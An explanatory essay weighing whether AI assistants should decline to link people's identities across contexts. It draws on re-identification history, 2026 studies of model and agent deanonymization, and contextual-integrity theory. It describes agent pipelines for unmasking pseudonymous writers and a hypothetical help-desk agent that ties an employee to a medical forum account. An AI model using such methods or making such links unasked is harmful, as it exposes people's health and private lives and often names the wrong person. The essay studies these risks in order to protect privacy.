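# Should AI assistants decline to link a person's identity across separate contexts?

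## What linking a person across contexts means

Most people keep parts of their lives apart. A nurse may appear under her own name on a hospital's staff page, under a nickname on a motorcycle forum and anonymously in a patient survey, and she expects people who meet her in one of these places not to know about the others. Each of these places is a *context*, a social setting with its own expectations about who may learn what. *Linking* means concluding that records, accounts or texts from different contexts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone names that person. AI assistants built on large language models can do this, sometimes while doing a task unrelated to anyone's identity. Whether they should decline is a question about both privacy and what an assistant is for, since plenty of legitimate work, such as catching a fraudster or merging two records of one patient, consists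 of linking.

It is common for people to use several names. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers who design internet protocols, assumes that a person has different identities in different contexts. People usually keep these identities separate by using a *pseudonym*, a stable name such as a username that has no public tie to a legal identity.

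An assistant can come upon a link in three situations. An agent that browses the web (a model that can look things up online and act on what it finds) may meet one person's traces on several sites within a single task. An agent that reads logs or datasets starts with many people's traces, which a company or hospital, for example, collected for its own purposes. And an assistant that serves many users may hear about the same person from two of them, or may carry facts about one user between sessions in *persistent memory*, a store that it can draw on later. If a user tells it about a divorce in March, it can then draw on that information when the same user wants help with a job application in June. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent memory among the places from which sensitive material can resurface in later conversations. The person concerned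 is also most likely to want the link when it comes from memory, since many users turn memory on to avoid repeating themselves.

Suppose a freight company in a city of one million people gives its staff an AI help-desk agent. The company is the *operator*, the business that deploys and instructs the model. Joan Pell, a night dispatcher, files tickets under her own name asking for screen-magnifying software and for the dispatch program to stop losing her high-contrast colours after every update. Some weeks later, a facilities manager asks the same agent to find out what people with poor eyesight say online about office equipment. One page the agent opens is from a forum for people with multiple sclerosis, where a user called tern_44 writes about dispatching lorries at night with a magnifier and high-contrast colours. Pell has not mentioned multiple sclerosis to her employer. The manager did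 not ask who tern_44 is and has no need to know.

If the agent connects the two anyway, that is *unrequested linking*, which means linking during a task that neither asks for it nor needs it. If Pell herself had asked the agent to collect her old forum posts, the same connection would be an *authorised link*, which means a link requested or permitted by the person concerned or by someone entitled to decide.

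The agent could draw three kinds of conclusion from that forum page. It could infer attributes, such as that tern_44 probably works nights and probably has trouble with small print, which describe the person without identifying them. It could link two pseudonyms by concluding that tern_44 also posts on a birdwatching site under another username. This doesn't reveal a real name, but it connects everything the person wrote to birdwatchers with a diagnosis. Or it could conclude that tern_44 is Joan Pell, which is *re-identification*, linking that ends in a real name or another direct identifier. Ko and colleagues distinguish inferring attributes from reconstructing an identity because reconstructing an identity takes more work. The agent has to gather clues, narrow down candidates and support a hypothesis about one particular person.

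The direction of the search also matters. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding the real person behind an account from finding a known person's hidden accounts, and both from matching one pseudonymous account to another. Its example of someone who starts from a known person is a stalker with a victim in mind. Pell's case also involves a known name and an unknown account, although nobody in the company means her any harm.

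When an agent has enough information to link two identities, it can do three distinct things. It can *notice* the link by concluding that tern_44 is Pell. It can *use* the link by letting that conclusion change what it does, such as moving her tickets up the queue as a medical matter or adding a line to her staff profile. And it can *say* the link, to the manager or to Pell. An agent can use the link without saying it, as when it quietly reorders the queue, or say it without using it in any other way, as when it mentions the match in a footnote to the manager's summary.

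Engineers made similar distinctions well before language models. Cooper and colleagues list as separate threats correlation (combining pieces of information about a person), identification, secondary use (using information without consent for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected) and disclosure, though their definition of secondary use also includes disclosure. They count correlation as a threat even when nobody discloses anything, because it gives whoever does it more power over people and defeats people's sense of what others know about them. The difference between these acts has practical consequences for Pell. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the test of privacy is whether information flows according to the norms of its setting. Pell wrote to fellow patients, and the norms of that setting do not allow the agent to pass her words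 to her employer. It is harder to say whether they forbid the agent even to notice the connection.

### How ordinary facts single out one person

Each detail that tern_44 wrote is a *quasi-identifier*, a fact that identifies nobody by itself but narrows the possibilities when combined with others. The people who still fit everything known about an unnamed person make up that person's *anonymity set*, which can shrink very fast. Suppose that of the city's million residents, 1 in 500 works nights in freight, 1 in 200 uses a screen magnifier and 1 in 10 sets the screen to high contrast.

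| Clue | Shared by | People left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | everyone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Works nights in freight | 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| Uses a screen magnifier | 1 in 200 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Uses high-contrast colours | 1 in 10 | 1 | 3.3 |

The last column gives the same shrinkage in bits, where each bit halves the number of possible people. According to a primer by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population is worth −log₂ *p* bits. The clue about night work is therefore worth −log₂(1/500), or about 9.0 bits. Multiplying shares is equivalent to adding bits, so the three clues together come to about 19.9 bits. That is just enough to single out one resident of the city, because log₂ of 1,000,000 is also about 19.9. For all of humanity, at around 7 billion people, EFF put the requirement at just under 33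 bits.

This multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, and they seldom are. In EFF's example, a star sign provides 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing else about a person, but none to someone who already knows the birthday. Learning that the sign is Capricorn provides 1.63 bits to someone who knows only that the person was born in December. Pell's clues also overlap, since people who need a magnifier tend to want high contrast. If eight of the ten remaining residents use high contrast, that clue provides 0.3 bits instead of 3.3 and leaves eight people.

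Dependence between attributes can also make a person easier to identify. Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) describes a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Many people are under 65, and many people lived in that postcode, but fewer than twelve of its residents were under 65. She concludes that nobody can in general predict how rare a combination is from how rare its parts are.

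Even if the clues are independent, the 1 at the bottom of the table is an average, so more than one resident could fit all three. If Pell fits, and each of the other 999,999 residents has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting too, the chance that nobody else does is only about 37 percent. One more clue shared by 1 in 10 residents would raise it to about 90 percent. An agent that concluded from three clues that tern_44 is Pell would be badly overconfident, and its mistake could harm Pell, who would be falsely believed to be ill, or whoever tern_44 really is. Cooper and colleagues give such errors their own heading, "misattribution."

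An anonymity set depends on what the observer already knows. To the other patients on the forum, tern_44 could be any of a great many strangers. The help-desk agent has read Pell's tickets, so the way tern_44 writes is nearly enough for it to identify her. She may have been careful enough to stay anonymous to the readers she had in mind, but not to the agent.

### Records without names, 1997 to 2008

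Researchers and journalists linked real people's identities across contexts long before language models existed. In the 1990s, the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers, and sold to industry, the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members. The agency believed the records were anonymous, but they included postcode, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and one of those men lived in his postcode. The voter list could therefore supply the name missing from his medical records.

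Weld's case was not unusual. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the same three facts (postcode, birth date and sex) were likely to be unique for 87 percent of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The figure was 53 percent with town in place of postcode, and 18 percent with county. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63 percent for the original three facts.

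However, the voter list alone could not establish that the medical record was Weld's. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) points out that the list held 54,805 names in a city of roughly 99,000 people, so a man with Weld's birthday who had never registered to vote would not have appeared on it. Using census counts of 50-year-old men in the postcode, Barth-Jones estimates a 62 percent chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. The match was reliable because Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony and newspapers had reported the hospital and the diagnosis. The help-desk agent faces the same problem. It has only one firm's tickets, so Pell may be the only person in them who fits, while others in the city fit too.

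In the summer of 2006, the internet company AOL published a set of search queries for researchers. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) reports 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number but kept every query from one account under the same number. That number was in effect a pseudonym, and anyone could use it to link an account's queries without a second database. In the New York Times article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) reported how searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a nearby subdivision and for several people named Arnold led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She confirmed that the searches were hers.

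They had the right woman, and a reader of her searches could still have got her wrong. Arnold had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and explained to Barbaro and Zeller that she researched her friends' illnesses to calm their worries. A correct link can carry false conclusions along with it. (An account can also have several users, as the World Privacy Forum noted, so that one number may mix the searches of a whole household.)

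The third episode showed that there is no short list of dangerous facts to delete. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much someone would have to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Singling out one subscriber among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Their algorithm scores every record by how well it fits the known ratings and dates, gives rarely watched films more weight, and declares a match only if the best score beats the second-best by a set margin. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates that might be off by two weeks, it could single out 99 percent of records. For 68 percent, two ratings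 with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried their method on a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on the Internet Movie Database. Two of them matched Netflix records. The best candidate was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next for one person and 15 for the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. Nobody independently confirmed the two identities, so the evidence for them is the size of the gap. From the ratings in one of the matched records, they worked out the person's politics and guessed at his religion, neither of which his public ratings had revealed. They warn, as EFF does with star signs, that one cannot just multiply the information gained per film by the number of films, because people who watch one film tend to watch certain others.

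A hospital can blur postcodes and birth dates before it publishes its data. Netflix had no such columns to blur, because any film could help identify someone, depending on what the person looking already knew. Help-desk tickets have the same problem, since a detail like "high-contrast colours" could help identify someone even though no privacy officer would mark it as a sensitive field.

Yet most pseudonymous people went undisturbed for years after 2008, because identifying them took skill and effort. Sweeney had trained in statistical disclosure control, the Times reporters put their effort into following one woman's trail, and Narayanan and Shmatikov had to build and tune an algorithm for one kind of data. Ko and colleagues say that taking names off records protected people because re-identification was costly, not because it was impossible. Lermen and colleagues call that protection practical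 obscurity, and current models have weakened it. Lermen and colleagues' agents cost $1 to $4 a profile, and Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that a model can often name a prolific writer from a single text. A skilled investigator would recognise the same signals. A human technician who had handled Pell's tickets could also have recognised tern_44, but he would have had to spend his evenings, unpaid, on a multiple sclerosis forum with her tickets in mind.

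## How well current models can link people

A current model can recognise some writers without looking anything up. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, list of possible authors or writing samples for comparison, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training. The most informative test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Only one member of the team, who had been the conference's programme co-chair, handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews.

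Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 49 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), was right for 5 percent. A list of candidates helps a great deal. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2 rose from 55 to 76 percent when it could choose from the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. The highest possible score was 84 percent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Employers, hospitals and shops hold lists of people, and the help-desk agent at Joan Pell's freight company has a list of the company's employees.

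ICML reviewers publish a lot under their own names, which makes them easier to recognise than most people. Reddit, a site of themed forums where people usually post under pseudonyms, is closer to Pell's situation. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 Reddit comments newer than the models' training data. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31 percent of them, and Opus 5.5, less than two months older, for 17 percent. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose with the number of times the user had posted in the same forum over a twelve-month period, from 2 percent for users with no posts to 13 percent for those with up to 50, 33 percent for 51 to 200, 54 percent for 201 to 500, and 69 percent for more than 500.

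The 31 percent is probably too high for Reddit as a whole, because every comment in the sample had at least 200 words, which gives a model more text to work with than most posts do. Results also varied widely between forums (79 percent in one about the programming language C++, 13 percent in one about anthropology). The comments came from the same accounts that the model had to name. Someone who opens a second account for a private matter may write there about other things and in another tone, and the test doesn't measure how often a model would connect that account to the first.

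### Whom a model can recognise

The best predictor of whether a model could identify a writer was its own familiarity with that person. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate, from 0 to 3, how well it knew the person. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 76 percent of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 3, and for none of those by people it had rated 0. Opus 5.5 failed on all 91 short stories by authors it did not know. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity rating was a better predictor of which accounts it could name than the number of posts each account had made.

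People unfamiliar to the models are therefore fairly safe from this kind of recognition for now, but that can change when a model reasons for longer. Fable 5.2's accuracy on accounts only slightly familiar to it rose from 8 percent at the lowest effort setting to 38 percent at the highest. That group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Fable 5.2 had no success with unfamiliar accounts until the highest setting, where its accuracy reached 8 percent.

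Knowledge of who works on what explains part of the models' success at identifying people. From five keywords about a recent research paper, Opus 5.5 named one of its authors 12 percent of the time. With the title and abstract it reached 53 percent, and with the full text 76 percent. Knowledge of the field helped much less with peer reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2 percent of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28 percent of the time from the review itself. Few reviewers reveal themselves by citing their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80 percent of those who did and 17 percent of the rest.

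The journalist Kelsey Piper had found the same ability in Claude Opus 4.7 seven months earlier, in April 2026. She recounts in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that she gave the model the first 125 words of an unpublished column, and it named her. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, so the model was not reading her account details. It also named her from a school progress report and from a 15-year-old college application essay. A reader objected that the model might favour Piper because some of her earlier attempts at this test could have ended up in its training data. Her tests cannot rule that out, though it would hardly explain success with thousands of ICML reviewers. When Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, the model failed to identify the writers.

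People who worry about being recognized might have an AI model rewrite their text first. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to hide the author's style but keep the meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to name the authors. Accuracy on private peer reviews fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17 percent to 10 percent. Rewriting hardly helped with research papers and fiction, because much of what identifies them is content. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it named the right author for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 across two rewrites. Fable 5.2, the strongest of the models at this task, was not tested on rewritten text, so rewriting may protect less against it.

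### Agents that search

Suppose Pell has published nothing under her own name. A model working from memory would have no way to link tern_44 to her. An agent with search tools, or with two sets of records to compare, does not need prior knowledge of her.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each person based on what was left. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the others. Its *precision*, the share of proposed matches that are right, was 90 percent, and its *recall*, the share of true matches that it found, was 67 percent. Their experiments with this agent cost less than $2,000 in total.

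For larger collections, they designed a fixed procedure with four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. A model first extracts details from each person's writing that might identify them. A search then finds the most similar profiles in the other collection, and a model reasons over the leading candidates and chooses one or none. The last stage gives each proposed match a confidence score, so users can discard matches below a chosen threshold, which leaves fewer matches but also fewer mistakes.

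Lermen and colleagues used this procedure to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 percent precision, it found 45.1 percent of them. Search without the reasoning stage found 4.4 percent, and a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1 percent. At 90 percent precision, the procedure's recall fell only from 68 percent among 1,000 accounts to 55 percent among 89,000.

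Lermen and colleagues point out that the people in these tests were easier to find than most. Researchers can check a match only if the true identity is available somewhere, and someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is probably not trying to hide. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. The procedure could use only the person's opinions of films, and at 99 percent precision it matched 2.8 percent of the users. Recall was higher for people who had mentioned more films in both places. At 90 percent precision, it was 3 percent for those who had mentioned one film and 48 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

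Two studies tested whether models could identify people who had not advertised their identities. Both used interviews with professionals about their use of AI, from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and traced 6 of those to particular publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have one author and so identify one person. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 of the same scientists and believe they identified 9, although neither they nor Li could confirm the matches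 with the scientists themselves.

In a follow-up study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. To test models against known answers, they also had a model write 822 imitation interviews, each based on a real person who had answered questions from the public on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of these interviews, and two of the five best were open-weight models. A benchmark whose subjects have all put their careers online can give a figure many times higher than a search through ordinary interviews. But 3.4 percent is a minimum, because nobody knows who the other participants are or how many of them a better search would find.

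Standard redaction did little to protect people whom the models could identify. Wen and Li masked the named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews with such people, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85 percent of them. Three of the models could also name 15 to 28 percent of the speakers in the full set without search. Search let the models identify more people and check their guesses.

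Agents can also identify people from location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated three weeks of phone positions around the real home and work addresses of 43 volunteers in Switzerland, and gave the traces to an agent that could consult public web pages and registers. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, and each trace took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24. The researchers' own searches had shown that only 25 of the 43 were identifiable, so the agent identified 72 percent of those it could have. A 2007 attempt identified about 5 percent of 172 drivers. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because half of the Swiss volunteers lived in single-household buildings, where an address is nearly enough to identify someone, and because simulated traces are tidier than a real person's movements.

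### How often models decline

All of these tests explicitly asked for an identification, and the models mostly complied. The tests did not measure how often agents make links that nobody asked for. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models that Desai and colleagues tested, but each refused on under 2 percent of documents through the API, which developers use to send text directly to a model. That figure includes both written refusals and blocks by the provider.

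The way in made a large difference. Through the API, Fable 5.2 gave no answer on 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, it gave none on 323, or about a quarter. Desai and colleagues followed this up with 500 comments and 500 peer reviews, using both routes and two wordings of the question. The share of comments on which Fable 5.2 declined in its answer ranged from 3 to 89 percent. The model and the comments were the same throughout, so there is no single rate at which Fable 5.2 declines to link people, and a figure from one product says little about another. (A determined user can also turn to a model that refuses less.)

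Few of these refusals were about privacy. Of the 642 refusals that Fable 5.2 wrote on Reddit comments through Claude Code, 607 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person, 48 mentioned privacy and 21 mentioned anonymity, with some giving more than one reason. Anonymity came up more often in refusals on peer reviews, where it is an explicit rule (213 of 473). These results should only partly reassure someone who thinks that assistants should decline such requests. A refusal based on the risk of error loses its basis as the model becomes more accurate, and a correct match can harm a pseudonymous writer as much as a wrong one, often more.

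When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, accuracy on one sample of interviews fell from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it while searching.

### When the match is wrong

A model's stated confidence is some guide to whether its answer is right. On recent public texts (stories, papers, Reddit comments and journal reviews, but not the ICML set), Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 percent or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were correct. Those made up about four fifths of all its correct answers. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80 percent or more in only 0.3 percent of all its answers.

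An operator cannot assume that threshold will work for another model. Desai and colleagues found that when models stated a confidence of 25 percent or more, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right about half the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 7 percent of the time. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43 percent, but its accuracy was 5 percent. Wen and Li also found that keeping only the names a model marked as high-confidence raised precision to between 89 and 97 percent for six of their set-ups, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44 percent of the time when it marked its confidence as high.

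A low error rate can still produce mostly wrong matches if few of the people sought have a match to find. Lermen and colleagues give the relationship as a formula:

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Here *p* is the share of the people sought who have a match in the material. *T* is the share of those people whom the agent matches correctly (its recall), and *M* is the share it matches to the wrong person. *F* is the share of people without a match for whom the agent proposes one anyway. The numerator counts correct matches, and the denominator counts all proposed matches.

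Suppose that a capable and fairly careful agent looks for 10,000 people, and 1 in 100 of them has a match. Of the 100 people with a match, the agent would correctly identify 50 (*T* = 0.5) and link 2 to the wrong person (*M* = 0.02). It would also propose a match for 99 of the 9,900 people who have none (*F* = 0.01). In total, 50 of its 151 proposed matches would be right.

| Share of people with a match (*p*) | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
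|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 150 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 110 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 101 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The agent has the same recall and makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in every row, but as *p* falls, there are fewer true matches relative to false ones.

In the Hacker News test, everyone had a LinkedIn page, so *p* was 1 and the 90 percent precision depended only on *T* (0.67) and *M* (0.07). The test did not measure *F*. If the agent misnamed people who cannot be found as often as it misnamed those who can, and only 1 person in 100 could be found, about 8 percent of the names it gave would be right.

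Lermen and colleagues expect better results, because they see no reason why a well-calibrated procedure should guess wrongly more often on ordinary profiles than on the ones they tested. In another experiment, they included about 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They report that with a strict enough threshold, the procedure would still find about 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision, even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match. To be that precise, the procedure could wrongly match at most about one in a million of the people who have no match, and a sample of 5,000 is too small to confirm a rate that low. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no errors in the sample, but only about 4 percent of the names found in such a search would be right. The experiment shows that a strict threshold can make false matches rare, but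 not that they are rare enough for a search in which almost nobody has a match.

The location study by Thees and colleagues also included 18 people whom the researchers could not identify themselves. The agent's only wrong name was for one of these people. The group is too small to give a usable estimate of *F*, but the error shows that a cautious agent can name someone when it should have abstained.

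False matches are not random. When Piper tested a passage that a friend had written in a private chat channel, the model named two other people from the channel, including Piper herself. It mistook another friend for a different member of their circle. In The Argument, she attributes these errors to habits of style that people pick up from their social groups. If she is right, the person wrongly identified as the author of an anonymous text will often be someone who knows the real author, works in the same place and has written more in public. Such mistakes are hard to spot because the wrong person is plausible.

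The same arithmetic applies to Pell's company. Suppose the multiple sclerosis forum has 2,000 members and Pell is the only one who works at the company. An agent with the error rates in the table, comparing every member with the company's staff, would have an even chance of finding her. It would also match about 20 other members to employees who had never used the forum. About 2 percent of its matches would be right. A manager could not easily tell whether a particular match was right, because a model can give reasons for a wrong name as readily as for a right one. Piper thought many of the reasons the models gave for naming her were "absolute nonsense" even though the name was correct.

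Asking a model the same question several times helps a little in telling guesses from correct identifications. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same Reddit comments five times, it was right all five times on 25 percent of them and wrong all five times on 63 percent, but its wrong answers often changed from one run to the next. A changing name is therefore a sign of a guess, though a consistent one can still be wrong. An agent that comes across a link in the middle of another task also has little reason to repeat the question.

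The employee is worse off than the manager. She may never learn that anyone has connected her with the forum. If she does, she can deny it only by discussing her health with her employer, the conversation Pell uses a pseudonym to avoid.

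## The case for declining: information should keep to the setting where it was given

Joan Pell told the help desk that she needs a screen magnifier and, if she is tern_44, she told a forum full of strangers that she has multiple sclerosis. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a better account of what she stands to lose when an agent connects the two facts than the view that privacy means secrecy does. On that view, she would have little to complain about, since she kept neither fact secret.

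Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed her theory to deal with surveillance in public places, which earlier theories of privacy had handled badly. She argued that every setting has norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, describes two kinds. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, so a patient discusses his body, but not his salary, with a doctor. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards.

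Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes these flows of information in more detail. Nissenbaum (2019) identifies five parameters of a flow in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. The *sender* passes the information on, the *recipient* gets it, and the *subject* is the person it is about. The *information type* is what it concerns, such as symptoms or grades. The *transmission principle* is the condition under which it passes, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because a law requires it. People are identified by their roles, so the same woman may be an employee in one flow and a patient in another. Changing a single parameter can make a proper flow improper. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's symptoms with a specialist but not with an advertiser.

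Nissenbaum presumes that entrenched norms are right. If a new practice changes the actors, the information type or the transmission principle, she counts it as a violation on its face, and its defenders must show that it is morally better than what it replaces. She favors established norms because she sees them as a compromise a society has already reached between competing interests.

Defenders of a new practice can overcome the presumption against it on three grounds: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting itself. Nissenbaum's book gives the example of doctors who must report certain diseases to public health officials. Reporting breaks confidentiality, but she accepts it both because other people's interests outweigh the patient's and because it serves the aims of health care.

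In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed the theory in formal logic. Each norm becomes a formula about who may send what to whom, and it can refer to earlier or later events, such as consent or a duty to notify. Software can then check a log of messages for flows that break the norms. Researchers still use the scheme. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), for instance, specifies all five parameters for simulated conversations in which one party tries to obtain another's bank details or home address. But a rule that protects employees' health information applies only if the software can identify the subject as an employee, so it would not cover a post by tern_44 until someone linked that account to a member of staff.

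### Two proper records and an improper one

The table applies the five parameters to each of the two records separately, then to the combined record the agent would create for the facilities manager. It assumes the match is correct.

| Parameter | Help-desk ticket | Forum post | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Pell, as an employee | tern_44, as a patient | The agent |
| Recipient | The help desk | Other patients, and anyone else who opens the page | The facilities manager |
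| Subject | Joan Pell | tern_44 | Joan Pell |
| Information type | The software and colours she needs | A diagnosis, and ways of coping with it at work | An employee's diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | To get equipment that works | Mutual help, under a pseudonym | None that Pell agreed to |

The ticket and the forum post are both ordinary. Employees tell a help desk what they need and seldom have to explain why, and patients go to the forum to trade this sort of advice. The agent's visit to the forum is probably acceptable too, if it reports only that an unnamed user likes a certain magnifier.

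The joined record has a sender that neither setting provided for and a recipient whom Pell had chosen not to tell. Its subject is a named employee instead of a pseudonym, and its information type has changed from what she needs to what she has. If the agent reaches the conclusion and tells nobody, there is no recipient, and it is harder to say whether the agent has breached a norm. If Pell herself had asked the agent to find her old posts, she would be both the recipient and the subject, and she would have consented by asking.

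Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest greets the priest and says that he was the first person to confess to him. Neither remark identifies the murderer on its own, but anyone who heard both knows that the guest confessed to murder. In the 1980s, US agencies drew the same kind of inference when they matched lists of welfare recipients against lists of federal employees to catch fraud. Congress was worried enough by the practice to pass the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988.

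Nissenbaum argues that a conclusion drawn from data falls under the norms for what it reveals, so norms about pregnancy apply however a shop learned that a customer is pregnant. Companies have tended to assume instead that a shop entitled to a customer's purchase history is also entitled to infer her pregnancy from it. Nissenbaum suggests that what shopping lists can reveal may even justify stricter rules for the lists. By the same reasoning, the norms about employees' health cover the statement that Joan Pell has multiple sclerosis, even though the agent started from her display settings. The link also turns everything else tern_44 has written into information about Pell.

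### When every step is lawful

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) puts the argument from combination into legal terms. It calls a privacy harm *compositional* if three conditions hold: each step is lawful on its own, each step was needed for the information to reach the point where it did harm, and the chain as a whole breaks the rules of the setting where the person gave the information, with a real effect on that person. For example, someone confides a secret to a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest who hears it there later repeats it to the first person's employer.

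Their main example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets people withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, with its memory turned on, about the fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft leaves out the cancer but mentions routine hospital check-ups and time off work for a "health-related" reason. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. Someone reviewing the chatbot would find a secure memory that the user chose to turn on, and someone reviewing the insurer would find software that accurately assessed what the applicant submitted. KC and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's step might already break the European rule that limits personal data to the purpose for which a company collected it, but they answer that a purpose as broad as "personalised assistance"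 would cover it.

Pell's case fits this definition only in part. The tickets, the forum post and the manager's request are all lawful, and the harm depends on all three. But making the link is itself a step, and a reviewer who saw it would probably object. The reviewer would miss it only if it were part of something ordinary, such as one sentence in a long summary. KC and colleagues also exclude cases in which a single company combines data it already holds, because data-protection law covers those. Pell's employer would have both pieces through one agent. Their paper is a legal argument without experiments, so it cannot show how common such harms are.

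It does help show when a check has to happen. If the agent (or the software around it) checks only whether it may open each source, it will approve the tickets and then the forum. It has to check again before it combines them. That requires tracking where each fact came from, which KC and colleagues also want assistants' memory to do. They warn that a memory that selects facts only by how relevant their meaning is to the current request will tend to carry them into the wrong setting.

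### Why declining should be the default

People have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and others benefit when they can. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. A patients' forum also depends on candour. If members expected their employers' assistants to recognise them, those with the most to lose would probably stop posting first, and the other members would no longer get their advice.

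Some people fear consequences at work if their disability becomes known. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. One had worked for the same employer for five and a half years without naming their condition. Another had written their disability into an assistant's instructions and later applied for an internship at the company behind one of the assistants they used. The company turned them down quickly, and they wondered whether somebody there had looked at their conversations.

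Pell is also absent when the agent decides. A user who is present can correct an assistant's mistakes. One interviewee in the study by Taheri and colleagues, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had started to treat facts about a client as facts about the interviewee, and now regularly asks it what it knows and corrects the errors. Pell cannot do this because she doesn't know about the match. The agent cannot ask for her consent without revealing to her that it suspects the link, and it has only the manager's request to go on.

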